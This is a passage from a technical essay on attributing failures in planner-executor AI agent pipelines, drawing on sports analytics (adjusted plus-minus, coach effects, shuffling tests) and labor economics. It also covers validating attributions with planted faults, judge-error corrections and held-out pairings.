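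Without the mixed pairings, ridge splits the gap evenly because it penalizes the squares of the effects. The squares of 0.10 and 0.10 add up to 0.020, while those of 0.05 and 0.15 add up to 0.025. The even split therefore comes from the penalty formula rather than from the log. If the evaluator penalized planner effects four times as heavily as executor effects, the split would be about 0.04 for the planner and 0.16 for the executor. Terner and Franks warn that the ratings of players who often share the court depend on the exact penalty in the same way.

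Ridge also shifts some credit when all four pairings are present. With λ = 200, some of X's credit goes to the planner that usually worked with it, so the planner gap rises slightly even though the penalty is supposed to shrink the ratings.

Every way of dividing the 0.20 gives the same predictions for these two pairings, so testing the ratings on new runs of them wouldn't reveal a bad split. Detecting one requires testing the ratings on a pairing missing from the log.

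The log can omit some pairings, though. Picturing the log as a graph helps show which ones, with a dot for each planner and executor and a line between any two that have worked together. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, an additive model can estimate all the gaps. Hardy and colleagues give a short proof of this for models and scaffolds. Here, restoring the 100 runs of A with Y would be enough. Comparing A's results with X to its results with Y gives the executor gap, and comparing A's results with Y to B's results with Y gives the planner gap.

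Hardy and colleagues also stress that a Bayesian prior, which plays the same role as the ridge penalty, can't supply evidence about components that no path connects. Their leaderboard data are connected, but some of the links are weak. One scaffold appears in eight of the nine benchmarks, and removing the AssistantBench runs would disconnect a scaffold used for Online-Mind2Web.

Even when the dots are connected, there may be too few mixed runs for a useful answer. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs were mixed, 10 of each kind, the planner gap would have a margin of error of about ±0.22. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) gives an example of a ten-minute game in which player P always appears with player Q, but Q plays one minute without P. The team loses that minute by two points, and plain adjusted plus-minus rates P at 2 and Q at 0. If the team had tied that minute, the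 ratings would have been reversed.

The evaluator should therefore count the mixed runs before fitting anything. If there are very few, running more is the most useful step. If that isn't possible, the combined gap is the only defensible result.

### When a router sends hard tasks to the stronger executor

A fair comparison also requires tasks of similar difficulty. Many pipelines have a router, often the planner itself, that sends difficult work to the strongest executor. That executor's success rate then reflects the difficulty of its tasks as well as its ability.

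Suppose a router splits 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard, between executors X and Y. X succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and Y succeeds on 80% and 40%, so X is 10 points better on both kinds. The router sends X 400 of the hard tasks and 100 of the easy ones, and Y gets the rest. X then succeeds in 58% of its runs and Y in 72%, so the better executor looks 14 points worse.

Adding difficulty to the regression solves this only if the log measures difficulty accurately. If a judge labels tasks as easy or hard and is right 80% of the time, X still looks almost 8 points worse after the adjustment. The judge labels many hard tasks as easy, and most of those went to X.

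In a benchmark, each task can have its own difficulty term because several pairings attempt it. Most tasks in an ordinary log appear only once, so the evaluator has to estimate difficulty from the task's features. Ge and colleagues do this for coding tasks, using the problem statement, the tests, the state of the repository and the reference solution. But a router may route tasks based on something the log doesn't record, such as the contents of an attached file. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (Zhou and Guan, 2026) describes the same problem in basketball, where information available to coaches but not to researchers can affect both who plays and how the team does.

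Backup executors are a more extreme case. Suppose the planner calls executor Z only after X has failed twice. Z appears only in runs that are already going badly, so the regression will give it a poor rating even if it rescues many of them. The evaluator can avoid this by rating the executors that the planner assigned at the start and treating the backup as part of the pipeline. Z then needs a different test, such as replaying the same failed runs with and without it. Basketball analysts have a related problem with minutes played after the result is no longer in doubt, and Rosenbaum gives those minutes little or no weight.

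The most reliable solution is to assign some tasks at random. A pipeline with 10,000 runs a month could bypass the router in a tenth of them and choose between X and Y by coin toss. Those 1,000 runs would be enough to measure the executor gap to within about 6 points, whatever information the router normally uses to assign tasks. Choosing the planner at random in the same runs would also provide the missing mixed pairings. However, some hard tasks would go to the weaker executor, which may be unacceptable if failures are expensive.

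Without random assignment, an adjusted rating describes how well the pipeline did when a component was present. Hardy and colleagues likewise say that their leaderboard data can't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

### Components that appear in only a few runs

A component with ten runs will have a very noisy rating. Rosenbaum combined all players with fewer than 250 minutes over two seasons into one group. Other analysts leave such players out of the regression, but then the rest of the line-up may get the credit or blame for what the omitted players did.

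In a pipeline, that could easily be the planner. Suppose planners A and B each have 300 runs, all with executor X. In 100 of A's runs, the developer also tried one of 20 experimental executors, for five runs each. Both planners succeed in 70% of runs without an experimental executor, and A succeeds in 40% of runs with one. A's overall success rate is therefore 60%, and a regression that ignores the experimental executors rates A 10 points below B. Adding one variable for whether a run included any experimental executor removes the gap.

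Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Dummy RAPM*, tested this idea on 16 NBA seasons. RAPM (regularized adjusted plus-minus) is the ridge version. They replaced the individual ratings of players who averaged less than about 10 minutes per appearance with a count of how many such players each team had on the court. The average error in predicting winning margins fell from 12.897 points without these counts to 12.856 with them, with improvements in 13 of the 16 seasons.

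The improvement is consistent but only 0.3%. Compared with giving every player an individual rating, the counts reduced the error by only 0.026 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). Ridge already keeps the ratings of rarely used players close to zero, so pooling them adds little. Pooling could matter more in a pipeline where a developer tests new executors with only one planner, as in the example.

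Another way to rate rare components is to use statistics about how they work. Rosenbaum estimated how players' ratings relate to statistics such as rebounds and steals, used those relationships to predict a second rating for each player, and averaged the two ratings. For executors, the statistics could be the share of tool calls that are badly formed or the share of planned steps completed. But Rosenbaum had data on 420 players, and a company with six executors couldn't estimate these relationships reliably.

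### When components work better together

Adjusted plus-minus assumes that a component adds the same amount whichever components it works with. Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders tested this assumption in *Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting* (2020), using six seasons of one widely used ridge-based rating. When the average rating of a player's teammates rose by one point, the player's own rating rose by 0.17 points in one analysis and 0.66 in another. If the adjustment completely removed the effect of teammates, the player's rating shouldn't have risen.

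Ghimire and colleagues conclude that good teammates make a player more productive. That is plausible, but ridge regression could produce part of the same pattern by spreading credit among players who often appear together, as it did between A and X. Either way, a player's rating with one set of teammates may not hold with another.

The crossed experiment in an earlier section shows how this could mislead an evaluator. The better planner added 0.20 with the reference executor and 0.40 with the better one. Suppose a log has 450 runs of each planner with the reference executor and 50 of each with the better executor. The linear regression would give a planner gap of 0.22. If the run counts for the two executors were swapped, it would give 0.38, even though the planners are the same and only the company's past choice of executor differs.

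Agents show signs of such interactions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task with three of the scaffolds and by three tasks with the fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku under one scaffold and with Sonnet under another, and came last under a third. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

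The evaluator can add an interaction term between planner and executor to the regression, but estimating it takes a lot of data. In the 1,000-run log, A's advantage over B is the same with both executors, so the estimated interaction is zero. But its 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.15, so the evaluator can't rule out an interaction as large as the gap between the executors.

Collecting more runs of the same pairings narrows this interval, but it doesn't show how a planner would do with other executors. Hardy and colleagues derive a limit that can be adapted to planners. If an evaluator tests every planner with the same *n* executors and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the planner ranking can't exceed

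σ²(planner) / [σ²(planner) + σ²(interaction)/*n*],

where 1 means that the ranking would be the same with any similar set of executors. If planner effects and interactions vary equally, the limit is 0.67 with two executors and 0.83 with five. In Hardy and colleagues' own data, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the ranking depended so much on the scaffold.

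The number of possible interactions grows quickly with team size. Josephs and Upton first add a variable for every pair of players, which adds 10 variables for a team of five. In their small example, P and Q then get almost identical individual ratings and become the highest-rated pair. Much of the credit that previously went to P alone now goes to the partnership.

Giving each trio and larger group its own variable would take too many variables, so the hypergraph method adds rows to the data instead. A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join more than two members. Each new row gives the combined results for all the time that one player, pair or larger group was on the court, and the regression still has only one variable per player. A pipeline could use pair terms only for pairs of one planner and one executor, which means 12 terms for three planners and four executors.

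As in the crossed design, the regression can't show whether the interaction belongs to the planner or the executor. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models with different harnesses (scaffolds), defines the harness's share of the variation in scores as the harness's own effect plus the whole interaction. That is reasonable for measuring how much the choice of harness matters, but assigning the whole interaction to the planner or the executor would make that component look more important by definition, so the interaction should be reported separately.

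An evaluator who only wants to choose the best pairing can rate each planner-executor pairing as a unit. *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026) does this for basketball line-ups. Most line-ups have played together very little, so the method starts from an informed prior estimate instead of zero. For a pipeline, the mixed-effects model with random interactions already works this way, because it keeps the estimate for a pairing with few runs close to the sum of its planner's and executor's separate effects.

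## Estimating the planner's effect as a coach's effect

The regressions in the previous section treat a planner as one more player, but its job is closer to a coach's. *Job Matches and Mobility of High Wage Workers* (Peeters and van Ours, 2026) lists a football manager's main tasks as picking the line-up, motivating the team, resolving conflicts and developing training routines. All of these affect the score only through the players, so it is hard to tell how much the manager contributed to a win.

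### Why a coach is harder to rate than a player

Adjusted plus-minus works for players because they go on and off the court during a game. The coach is there for every play, so if a team keeps one coach all season, no stint shows how the same players would do under someone else. A pipeline that has used only one planner has the same problem. The evaluator has to compare that planner with one from another period or another pipeline, where other things differ too.

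A coach also decides who plays, and a planner may similarly choose its executors. In the previous section's log of 1,000 runs, adjusting for the executors cut planner A's lead over planner B from 14 points to 5. This adjustment is correct if the developer assigned the executors. But if both planners were free to choose and A chose the better executor, X, more often, the other 9 points are also part of A's effect and should not be removed.

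Finally, a planner, like a coach, changes how well its team performs. If it always specifies "total revenue, not product sales", its executors will misread fewer tables, and if it checks their figures, it will hide some of the misreadings that remain. If executor X has only worked with that planner, you can't tell from the log how much of X's success comes from good instructions and checking.

### Coaches who change teams

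One way to separate coaches from teams is to follow coaches who move. Muehlheusser, Schneemann and colleagues (2016), in *The Contribution of Managers to Organizational Success*, did this for 21 seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league. Their model is

points per game = team effect + manager effect + half-season effect + error.

Comparing two managers who have worked for the same team shows which manager is better, and comparing a manager's results at two teams shows which team is stronger. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced this idea in labor economics in 1999 to separate what a worker would earn anywhere from what a firm pays everyone. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) explain in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* that a firm's average wage can be high because it pays well or because it employs people who would earn a lot at any firm.

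For a company with several pipelines, the planner corresponds to the manager and the rest of the pipeline to the team. If the evaluator has records of who played or which executors ran, they can estimate a separate effect for each player or executor instead of a single team effect.

The adjustment changed the Bundesliga rankings considerably. Among the 44 managers who had worked for at least two teams, Giovanni Trapattoni ranked second by average points but 36th by manager effect, because he had worked for strong teams. A manager at the 80th percentile was worth 0.30 more points per game than one at the 20th, compared with an average of 1.41 points per game.

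The manager effects also helped predict later seasons. Team effects alone explained 14% of the variation in later results, and adding manager effects raised this to 19%. However, a team's past average points alone explained 25%. Separating the two effects is useful for assigning credit, but it wasn't the best way to predict results.

### Which planners an evaluator can compare

The comparison only works within a connected set, a group of components linked by a chain of shared work, as the previous section required. *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data* (Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz, 2002) gives a procedure for finding these sets. It starts with one firm, adds everyone who has worked there, then adds every other firm where those people have worked, and repeats these steps until they add nothing new.

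Suppose a company has used planner A in its search and coding pipelines, planner B in its coding and finance pipelines, and planner C only in its support pipeline, which has never had another planner. Starting from the search pipeline, the procedure adds A, then coding, then B, then finance, and stops. The evaluator can compare A with B, but can't tell whether C is a good planner or support is an easy pipeline.

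In French wage data, the largest connected set included 84% of workers and 64% of firms. Muehlheusser and colleagues had to drop 8 of 37 teams because none of their managers had also worked for another team in the data. A company with a handful of pipelines may have only two or three in its largest connected set.

### The bias when few people move

Even in a connected set, the estimates are noisy if few people move, and this noise inflates the estimated variance between planners. Suppose planners' true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The variance of the estimates is then about 25 + 25 = 50, so planners seem to account for twice as much variance as they really do.

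Bonhomme and colleagues estimated this bias in five countries, where uncorrected estimates attribute 12–24% of the variation in wages to firms and corrected ones attribute 5–17%. The noise also hides the tendency of good workers to join well-paying firms. If the estimate for a firm is too high, the estimates for its workers tend to be too low, which makes good firms appear to employ worse workers than they do. The correlation between worker and firm effects was negative in three of the five countries before correction and positive in all five afterward.

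Thomas Tuchel, who had worked only for Mainz, had the highest estimated effect of the 103 Bundesliga managers, 0.83 points per game above the median manager among those who had changed teams. Mainz had the lowest estimated effect of the 29 teams, although it ranked 11th by points won. The only other Mainz manager who had lasted long enough to be in the data was Jürgen Klopp, who later moved to Dortmund. The estimate for Mainz therefore depended almost entirely on how Klopp did at the two clubs. If that estimate was too low, Tuchel's was too high by the same amount. Muehlheusser and colleagues call their own estimate for Tuchel implausible.

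A planner that has worked in only one pipeline could get too much credit or blame in the same way. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) recommends treating the effects as random, which avoids this bias but pulls every estimate towards the average, much as ridge regression does. Bonhomme and colleagues also suggest deleting some of the movers at random and estimating again. If the apparent differences between planners grow as the evaluator deletes runs of planners shared between pipelines, those differences are probably partly noise.

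The method also assumes that luck doesn't influence moves. This allows the best planners to work in the best pipelines, but the assumption is violated if a developer replaces a planner because it had an unlucky week. Football clubs do something similar, since Peeters and van Ours note that they fire under-performing managers. Results may then improve simply because the bad luck has ended, and the new manager gets the credit.

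### Whether players improve under a coach

Another approach is to examine the players' own performance instead of the team's results, so that a coach doesn't get credit just for having talented players. *The Role of Managers in Team Performance* (Berri, Leeds and colleagues, 2009) examined whether NBA players do better under particular coaches. It found that most coaches had no statistically significant effect. Some coaches with mediocre records had significantly improved their players' performance, while several successful coaches owed their records to talented teams.

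An evaluator could do the same by scoring each subtask and comparing executor X's success rate under planner A with its rate under planner B. This would measure how well the planners instruct X, but not how well they choose between X and other executors.

Unlike a basketball coach, the planner also decides what the subtasks are, which complicates the comparison. Suppose planner A splits the revenue task into two large subtasks, and X completes each correctly 90% of the time. Planner B splits it into six small ones, and X completes each correctly 95% of the time. X looks better under B, but if every subtask has to succeed and their outcomes are independent, A's runs succeed 0.9² = 81% of the time and B's 0.95⁶ = 74%. The evaluator should therefore have both planners hand over the same subtasks, or also report the success rate of whole runs.

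### Shuffling coaches' tenures

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, test whether leaders matter at all, using only the dates when each leader served. Their measure is *r*², the share of the variation in results that disappears when each leader's results are compared with that leader's own average. A high *r*² isn't enough, because teams have good and bad stretches for other reasons, and whoever is coach at the time will seem responsible. The test therefore compares the real coaches with coaches whose dates are scrambled:

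1. Calculate *r*² with the real coaches.
2. Shuffle the order of the coaches within each team, keeping each coach's tenure the same length and in one piece.
3. Calculate *r*² again with the shuffled coaches.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that fit better than the real order.

Suppose a team wins 60%, 64% and 40% of its games in three seasons. Coach A coached the first two and coach B the third. Each of A's seasons is 2 points from A's average, so *r*² is 0.98. The only other order puts B first, which gives A the seasons with 64% and 40%, and *r*² falls to 0.13. The real order fits better, as expected if the coaches differ. But with only two orders, this would happen half the time by chance, so the test needs more coaches or more teams.

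It also needs tenures of different lengths. If A and B had each served two seasons out of four, swapping them would leave the seasons in the same two groups, so *r*² wouldn't change.

Keeping each tenure in one piece matters because good seasons tend to follow good seasons. In simulations where leaders had no effect but results carried over from year to year, a standard test found leader effects far too often, but the shuffling test didn't.

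### What the test found

| Leaders and outcome | *r*², real order | Average *r*², shuffled | *p* | Estimated share of variation due to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA coaches, wins | 0.415 | 0.315 | under 0.001 | 30% |
| NFL coaches, wins | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.015 | 21% |
| Chief executives, cash holdings | 0.169 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 22% |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.41 | 0% |
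| US mayors, local employment | 0.608 | 0.606 | 0.43 | 7% |

The shuffling is necessary because mayors seem to explain 61% of the variation in employment, but they seem to explain just as much when their order is randomized.

For chief executives, only one of nine outcomes, cash holdings, had a *p*-value below 0.05. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result 37% of the time even if chief executives had no effect. Berry and Fowler point out that firms may be good at hiring, so that most chief executives perform about equally well. The same may be true of planner versions that differ only slightly in their prompts.

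The 30% for NBA coaches is probably a minimum. Berry and Fowler estimate the last column by comparing the gap between the two *r*² values with the gaps in simulated data, where they set the leaders' share themselves. Their simulations stop at a share of 30%. They also estimate US governors' effect on state revenue at exactly 30%, although the gap there is 0.280, almost three times the NBA gap of 0.100. Every 30.0% in their results therefore seems to mean "30% or more".

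These shares may also include some of the players' contributions, because Berry and Fowler adjust for the year, the quality of the opponents and home advantage, but not for the coach's own roster. If a team signs better players whenever it hires a new coach, the resulting improvement is counted as part of the coach's effect. Player changes at other times bias the estimate little, because they affect the real and shuffled orders about equally.

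Adjusting for the players would not necessarily be better, since recruiting them may be part of the coach's job. Berry and Fowler suggest this is one reason coaches seem to matter more in college football than in the NFL. Ideally, an analyst would adjust only for players the coach had no say in choosing. For a planner, that means adjusting for which executors were available, not which ones the planner used.

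### Why the test doesn't pick out good coaches

A low *p*-value shows that coaches differ, but not which ones are good. To assess Bill Belichick, who had coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons, Berry and Fowler separately simulated 10,000 leagues in which all coaches were equally good. A coach matched or beat his 17-season record in only five of them, so Belichick's success is very unlikely to be luck.

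Shorter records are much less informative. The best first season by any NFL coach was Adam Walsh's in 1945, but at least one coach did as well in 62% of the simulated leagues. Luck could easily explain every NFL coach's record through his first four seasons. A developer who has released 20 planner versions should be similarly skeptical of the one with the best first week.

Berri and colleagues found that most NBA coaches had no significant effect, while Berry and Fowler found a large effect of NBA coaches overall. The results may differ because a single coach's record is short, so even a real effect may not be distinguishable from zero, while Berry and Fowler's test combines the evidence from all coaches. The two studies also measure different things, since Berri and colleagues try to separate a coach's contribution from the players' talent.

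### Planner versions released one after another

Developers usually replace one version of a planner with another, as a team replaces its coach. The evaluator can treat weekly success rates as the team's results and each version's weeks in service as a coach's tenure, then shuffle the versions within each pipeline.

The main danger is that the executors change too. In a made-up example, suppose planner 1 runs in weeks 1–4 and planner 2 runs in weeks 5–10. Planner 2 is better by 2 percentage points, and a new executor adds another 8 points when it arrives.

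| New executor arrives in | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–10 | *r*², real order | *r*², shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 7 | 60% | 62% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Week 5 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.44 |

In the first row, planner 2's average is 7 points higher than planner 1's, which makes planner 2 look much better than it is. This doesn't distort the test's result, because the shuffled order fits better than the real one. Weeks 5–6 also show the planner's effect without the new executor, so a regression that adjusts for the executor would give the correct 2 points, assuming the tasks didn't change.

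In the second row, both changes happen in the same week. The real order now fits perfectly and the test points to the planner, although the executor accounts for most of the improvement. Adjusting for the executor wouldn't help because every run of planner 2 used the new executor. Developers who want to know which change helped should therefore avoid releasing a new planner and a new executor together.

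Two orders are also too few for a conclusion, as in the basketball example. A single pipeline needs at least four versions that served for different lengths of time. Four versions can come in 24 orders, so the real order would fit best by luck alone about 4% of the time. A team that releases a new version every two weeks can't use the test, because every shuffle gives the same *r*².

Rollbacks can also bias the test. Berry and Fowler work through a case in which all leaders are equally good, but anyone with a bad first term is replaced and nobody serves more than two terms. In planner terms, a version stays for a second week only if its first week was good. If 80% of weeks are good, the average squared error is 0.044 in the real order and 0.071 in the shuffled ones, so the test would tend to find differences that don't exist. If only 20% of weeks are good, the bias reverses and the test can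 miss real differences.

In sports this bias seems to be small. NFL coaches are much more likely to lose their jobs after a bad season, but in simulations with realistic firing rates, the false positive rate was at most 8.5% in any sport, compared with the intended 5%. But developers can roll back a planner within hours, so the bias in their estimates could be larger. They can check by simulating equally good planner versions under their own rollback rule.

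New versions may also have a bad first week while the developer fixes problems. Every real version then has exactly one such week, while a shuffled version may have none or several. Shuffled versions therefore differ more from one another, which makes the test less likely to detect real differences. Berry and Fowler found that this effect was negligible unless the initial drop was larger than the normal variation in results.

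### Assigning planner versions at random

The shuffling test assumes that the timing of a leadership change is unrelated to how well the team or pipeline would have performed without it. A league can't guarantee this, but a developer can by keeping both planners in use and assigning each new task to one of them by coin toss.

In the second row of the table, the new executor arrives in week 5. If both planners run throughout, planner 1 might succeed in 60% of its runs before the change and 68% afterwards, and planner 2 in 62% and 70%. The gap is 2 points in both periods, apart from chance variation. The developer doesn't need to know that the executor changed, because the change affects both planners' runs. The same is true of harder tasks, website failures and anything else that varies from week to week.

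Random assignment also shows which planner is better and by how much, which the shuffling test can't do. But the developer needs many runs to detect a small gap. If the success rates are 60% and 62%, it takes about 9,300 runs of each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A 5-point gap would take about 1,500 runs of each.

A randomized comparison captures the effect of everything the planner does after it receives the task, including choosing executors, instructing them and correcting their mistakes. The evaluator shouldn't adjust for the executors each planner used, since that would remove the benefit of choosing well from the estimate.

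To measure that benefit separately, the developer can replace the planner's choice of executor with a coin toss in a random half of the runs, as in a crossed design. Suppose planner A beats planner B by 14 points when each chooses its own executors and by 5 points when the developer assigns them by coin toss. Then A's better choices account for 9 of the 14 points, and its instructions and corrections account for the other 5.

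Even with random assignment, the comparison can be biased if the planners affect each other's runs. For example, planner 1 might save a wrong revenue figure in a shared memory that planner 2 later reads, which would make the two look more alike than they are. Giving each planner its own memory and assigning whole users instead of single tasks would prevent this, but runs by the same user aren't independent, so the developer would need more runs. The comparison would also favor planner 1 if the developer had spent months tuning the executors' prompts to suit it.

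Developers who can't run two planners at once can randomly choose which one runs each day, such as 10 days each out of 20, and clear any shared memory in between. There are 184,756 ways to choose those days, compared with two ways to order a pair of successive releases. The evaluator can then compare the observed gap between the planners with the gaps under other random schedules. This is still a shuffling test, but its main assumption now holds because the schedule was chosen at random.

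## Checking that the blame is in the right place

Any of these methods can attribute error to the wrong component, even when it gives a precise figure. An evaluator can test an attribution by planting faults in known places, by predicting results for planner-executor pairings that were not used to compute the ratings, and by repairing the blamed component to see whether the pipeline improves.

### Planting faults

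The evaluator starts with successful runs. In some, they corrupt the plan, for example by deleting the currency conversion. In others, they corrupt an executor's result, for example by changing 530 million to 480 million. They then let the pipeline continue, keep the runs that now fail, and check which component the method blames.

*Aegis* (2025) plants faults either by altering what an agent receives or by replacing what it returns. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injects one error. This method produced 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. AgenTracer also used planted faults, to make training data.

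Luan and colleagues' reruns showed that a successful run can fail on a second try with nothing changed, so an evaluator may blame a planted fault that did no harm. *Aegis* reduces this risk by starting from runs with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. An evaluator who can't do that should replay the same runs both with and without the fault.

Keeping only failed runs also affects the executor's label. If the planner catches a planted error, such as the 480 million figure, the run succeeds and is excluded, so the planner missed every executor fault that remains. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the planner was responsible for catching such faults.

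Some runs should contain both faults, because a method that always names one culprit can't get those right. *POIROT* (2026) includes such compound faults and counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the faulty components. Partial credit can be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) scored GPT-4.1 on the *Aegis* data with a measure that gives partial credit. GPT-4.1 got 50.0%, but blaming every agent got 49.2%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, GPT-4.1 got 20.7% and blaming every agent got 1.5%.

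### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose an evaluator plants 50 faults of each kind, and a judge gives these verdicts.

| Planted fault | Judge blames planner | Judge blames executor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in the plan | 45 | 5 |
| 50 in an executor's output | 20 | 30 |

The judge blames the planner for 90% of planner faults and 40% of executor faults. If planners cause a share π of natural failures and executors cause the rest, the judge will blame planners for

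0.90π + 0.40(1 − π) = 0.40 + 0.50π.

If π is 30%, the judge reports 55%. Working backwards from the reported figure gives the true share:

π = (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that it still works when the proportions of planner and executor errors differ between planted and natural failures, so planting 50 of each is fine even if executors cause 70% of natural failures.

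The correction changes the total but not the individual verdicts. In 200 natural failures, the judge would blame the planner for 54 of the 60 that the planner caused and 56 of the 140 that the executors caused. More than half of the runs it blames on the planner are therefore executor failures, and a developer who reads them to find the planner's faults will waste a lot of time.

The corrected share is also imprecise. With 200 natural failures, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 53%. Even with unlimited natural failures, the interval would be about 8% to 48%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 planted faults. Planting more executor faults would help most, since the judge's error rate is less certain for them than for planner faults, and executor faults make up most of the natural failures.

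With a judge this weak, it may be better not to use one. If human review or replays showed that the planner caused 12 of 40 randomly chosen natural failures, the interval for its share of failures would be about 18% to 45%. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human labels on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. None of the judges was accurate enough for a corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels directly.

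### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by the difference between the judge's two rates, here 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so it doubles any error in the numerator. With rates of 0.60 and 0.40, it would multiply the error by five. A judge that always blames the planner would get every planted planner fault right, but its two rates would be equal, so no correction would be possible.

The larger danger is that the judge's error rates on planted faults don't apply to natural ones. Suppose natural planner faults are subtler, so that the judge blames the planner for only 60% of them, but still blames it for 40% of executor faults. If planners still cause 30% of failures, the judge will report 46%, and the correction will give (0.46 − 0.40)/0.50 = 12%. The correction would then replace a 16-point overestimate with an 18-point underestimate.

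Planted faults often seem easier to find. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested the same whole-log judge on natural and planted failures of Magentic-One. The judge named the right agent in 50.0% of the natural failures and 80.4% of the planted ones, and the right step in 24.1% and 78.7%. Log length probably explains part of the gap, since step accuracy was only 52.6% on planted runs with more than seven agent steps. The labels for the natural failures are also experts' untested opinions, so some of the judge's apparent errors on those failures may be errors in the labels.

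A planted fault can also leave traces that no natural fault would. In 636 of 811 planted Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator's record of its instructions matched the log everywhere except at the planted step. Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing any judge. Xu and Gao found subtler traces in two other systems from *Who&When Pro*, where a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's reasoning in isolation found the planted error in 95–100% of runs. In the one system where they tested GPT-4.1, it found the error in 58.8% of runs after reading the whole log.

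These traces matter most for judges trained on planted faults. In one of the systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the error. Xu and Gao trained small models on that system's labels, and the models scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps, those scores fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points.

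Planted faults aren't easier for every judge, however. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both planted and natural errors, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted ones and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two kinds came from different mixes of tasks, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they show that the direction of the bias can depend on the judge.

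An evaluator should therefore check whether a simple classifier can detect the planted faults from single steps, and remove any cues that make this possible. Planting the kinds of fault that occur naturally, especially omissions, also helps. The most direct check is to compare the judge's error rates on planted faults with its error rates on a few dozen natural failures whose causes are known from replays.

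The error rates may not carry over to a new pipeline either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions using one set of judge error rates for both. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading one model's answers than the other's. So a developer who replaces the planner should plant new faults before comparing the new planner's share of failures with the old one's.

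### Predicting unseen pairings

Ratings from a regression don't label individual runs, so they need a different test. The evaluator removes every run of one planner-executor pairing, fits the ratings to the remaining runs, and uses them to predict the missing pairing's success rate. Both the planner and the executor must still appear with other partners in the remaining runs. The evaluator repeats this for each pairing and compares the prediction errors with those of a simple guess, such as the overall success rate.

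In the 1,000-run log from an earlier section, leaving out the pairing of planner A with executor Y leaves success rates of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50. From these, an additive model predicts 0.70 + 0.50 − 0.65 = 0.55 for A with Y, which matches the rate they achieved. In the crossed experiment, the same calculation predicts 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.60 for the best pairing, which succeeded in 0.80 of its runs. Using log-odds raises the prediction only to 0.61. Separate ratings for the planner and the executor would mislead anyone choosing a new pairing in that experiment.

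Basketball analysts face this problem whenever a coach tries a new line-up. Petridis and Pelechrinis rated players on the 2022–23 NBA season, then predicted points per possession for each week of 2023–24 by fitting their line-up model, L-RAPM, to all earlier weeks of that season. A line-up that had never played together had no results of its own, so its predicted rating was the league average plus the sum of its five players' ratings. For possessions with such line-ups, the typical error was about 5% lower than from always predicting the league average.

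That test's baseline is weak because it ignores who is playing. The result shows that individual ratings carry over to new line-ups to some extent, but not that they divide credit correctly among teammates. For a pipeline, a stronger baseline would be the planner's raw success rate with its other executors.

Footballers who change clubs provide a similar test. Dinsdale and Gallagher (2022), in *Transfer Portal*, trained a neural network to predict 13 statistics, such as shots and passes, for a player's first 1,000 minutes at a new club. Its inputs included the playing style and strength of both clubs and leagues. They tested it on 2,659 transfers and 8,677 cases where the player stayed, and compared it with a baseline that assumed players would perform as before. Its squared error was 49% lower than the baseline's for transferred players, and 21% lower for all players combined. A player's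 surroundings evidently affect these statistics a great deal, although shots and passes measure what a player does rather than how much the player helps the team win.

In the closest test on AI agents, Ge and colleagues held out combinations of language model and scaffold whose parts each appeared elsewhere in the data. They predicted which tasks a new combination would solve by adding the ability ratings of its two parts, and these predictions were significantly better than those based on each task's average success rate. But they measured only whether solved tasks received higher predicted probabilities than unsolved ones. A developer choosing a pairing also needs to know whether tasks given an 80% chance of success are solved about 80% of the time.

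Analysts also check whether ratings are repeatable. *Maximizing performance with an eye on the finances* (2019), a study of football transfers, tested its player ratings on 13,800 match forecasts. It also split the data randomly in half 20 times to see how well the ratings from the two halves agreed. Repeatability alone proves little, because ridge regression splits the blame evenly when a log has no mixed pairings, and the same even split would appear in both halves.

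### Repairing both components at equal cost

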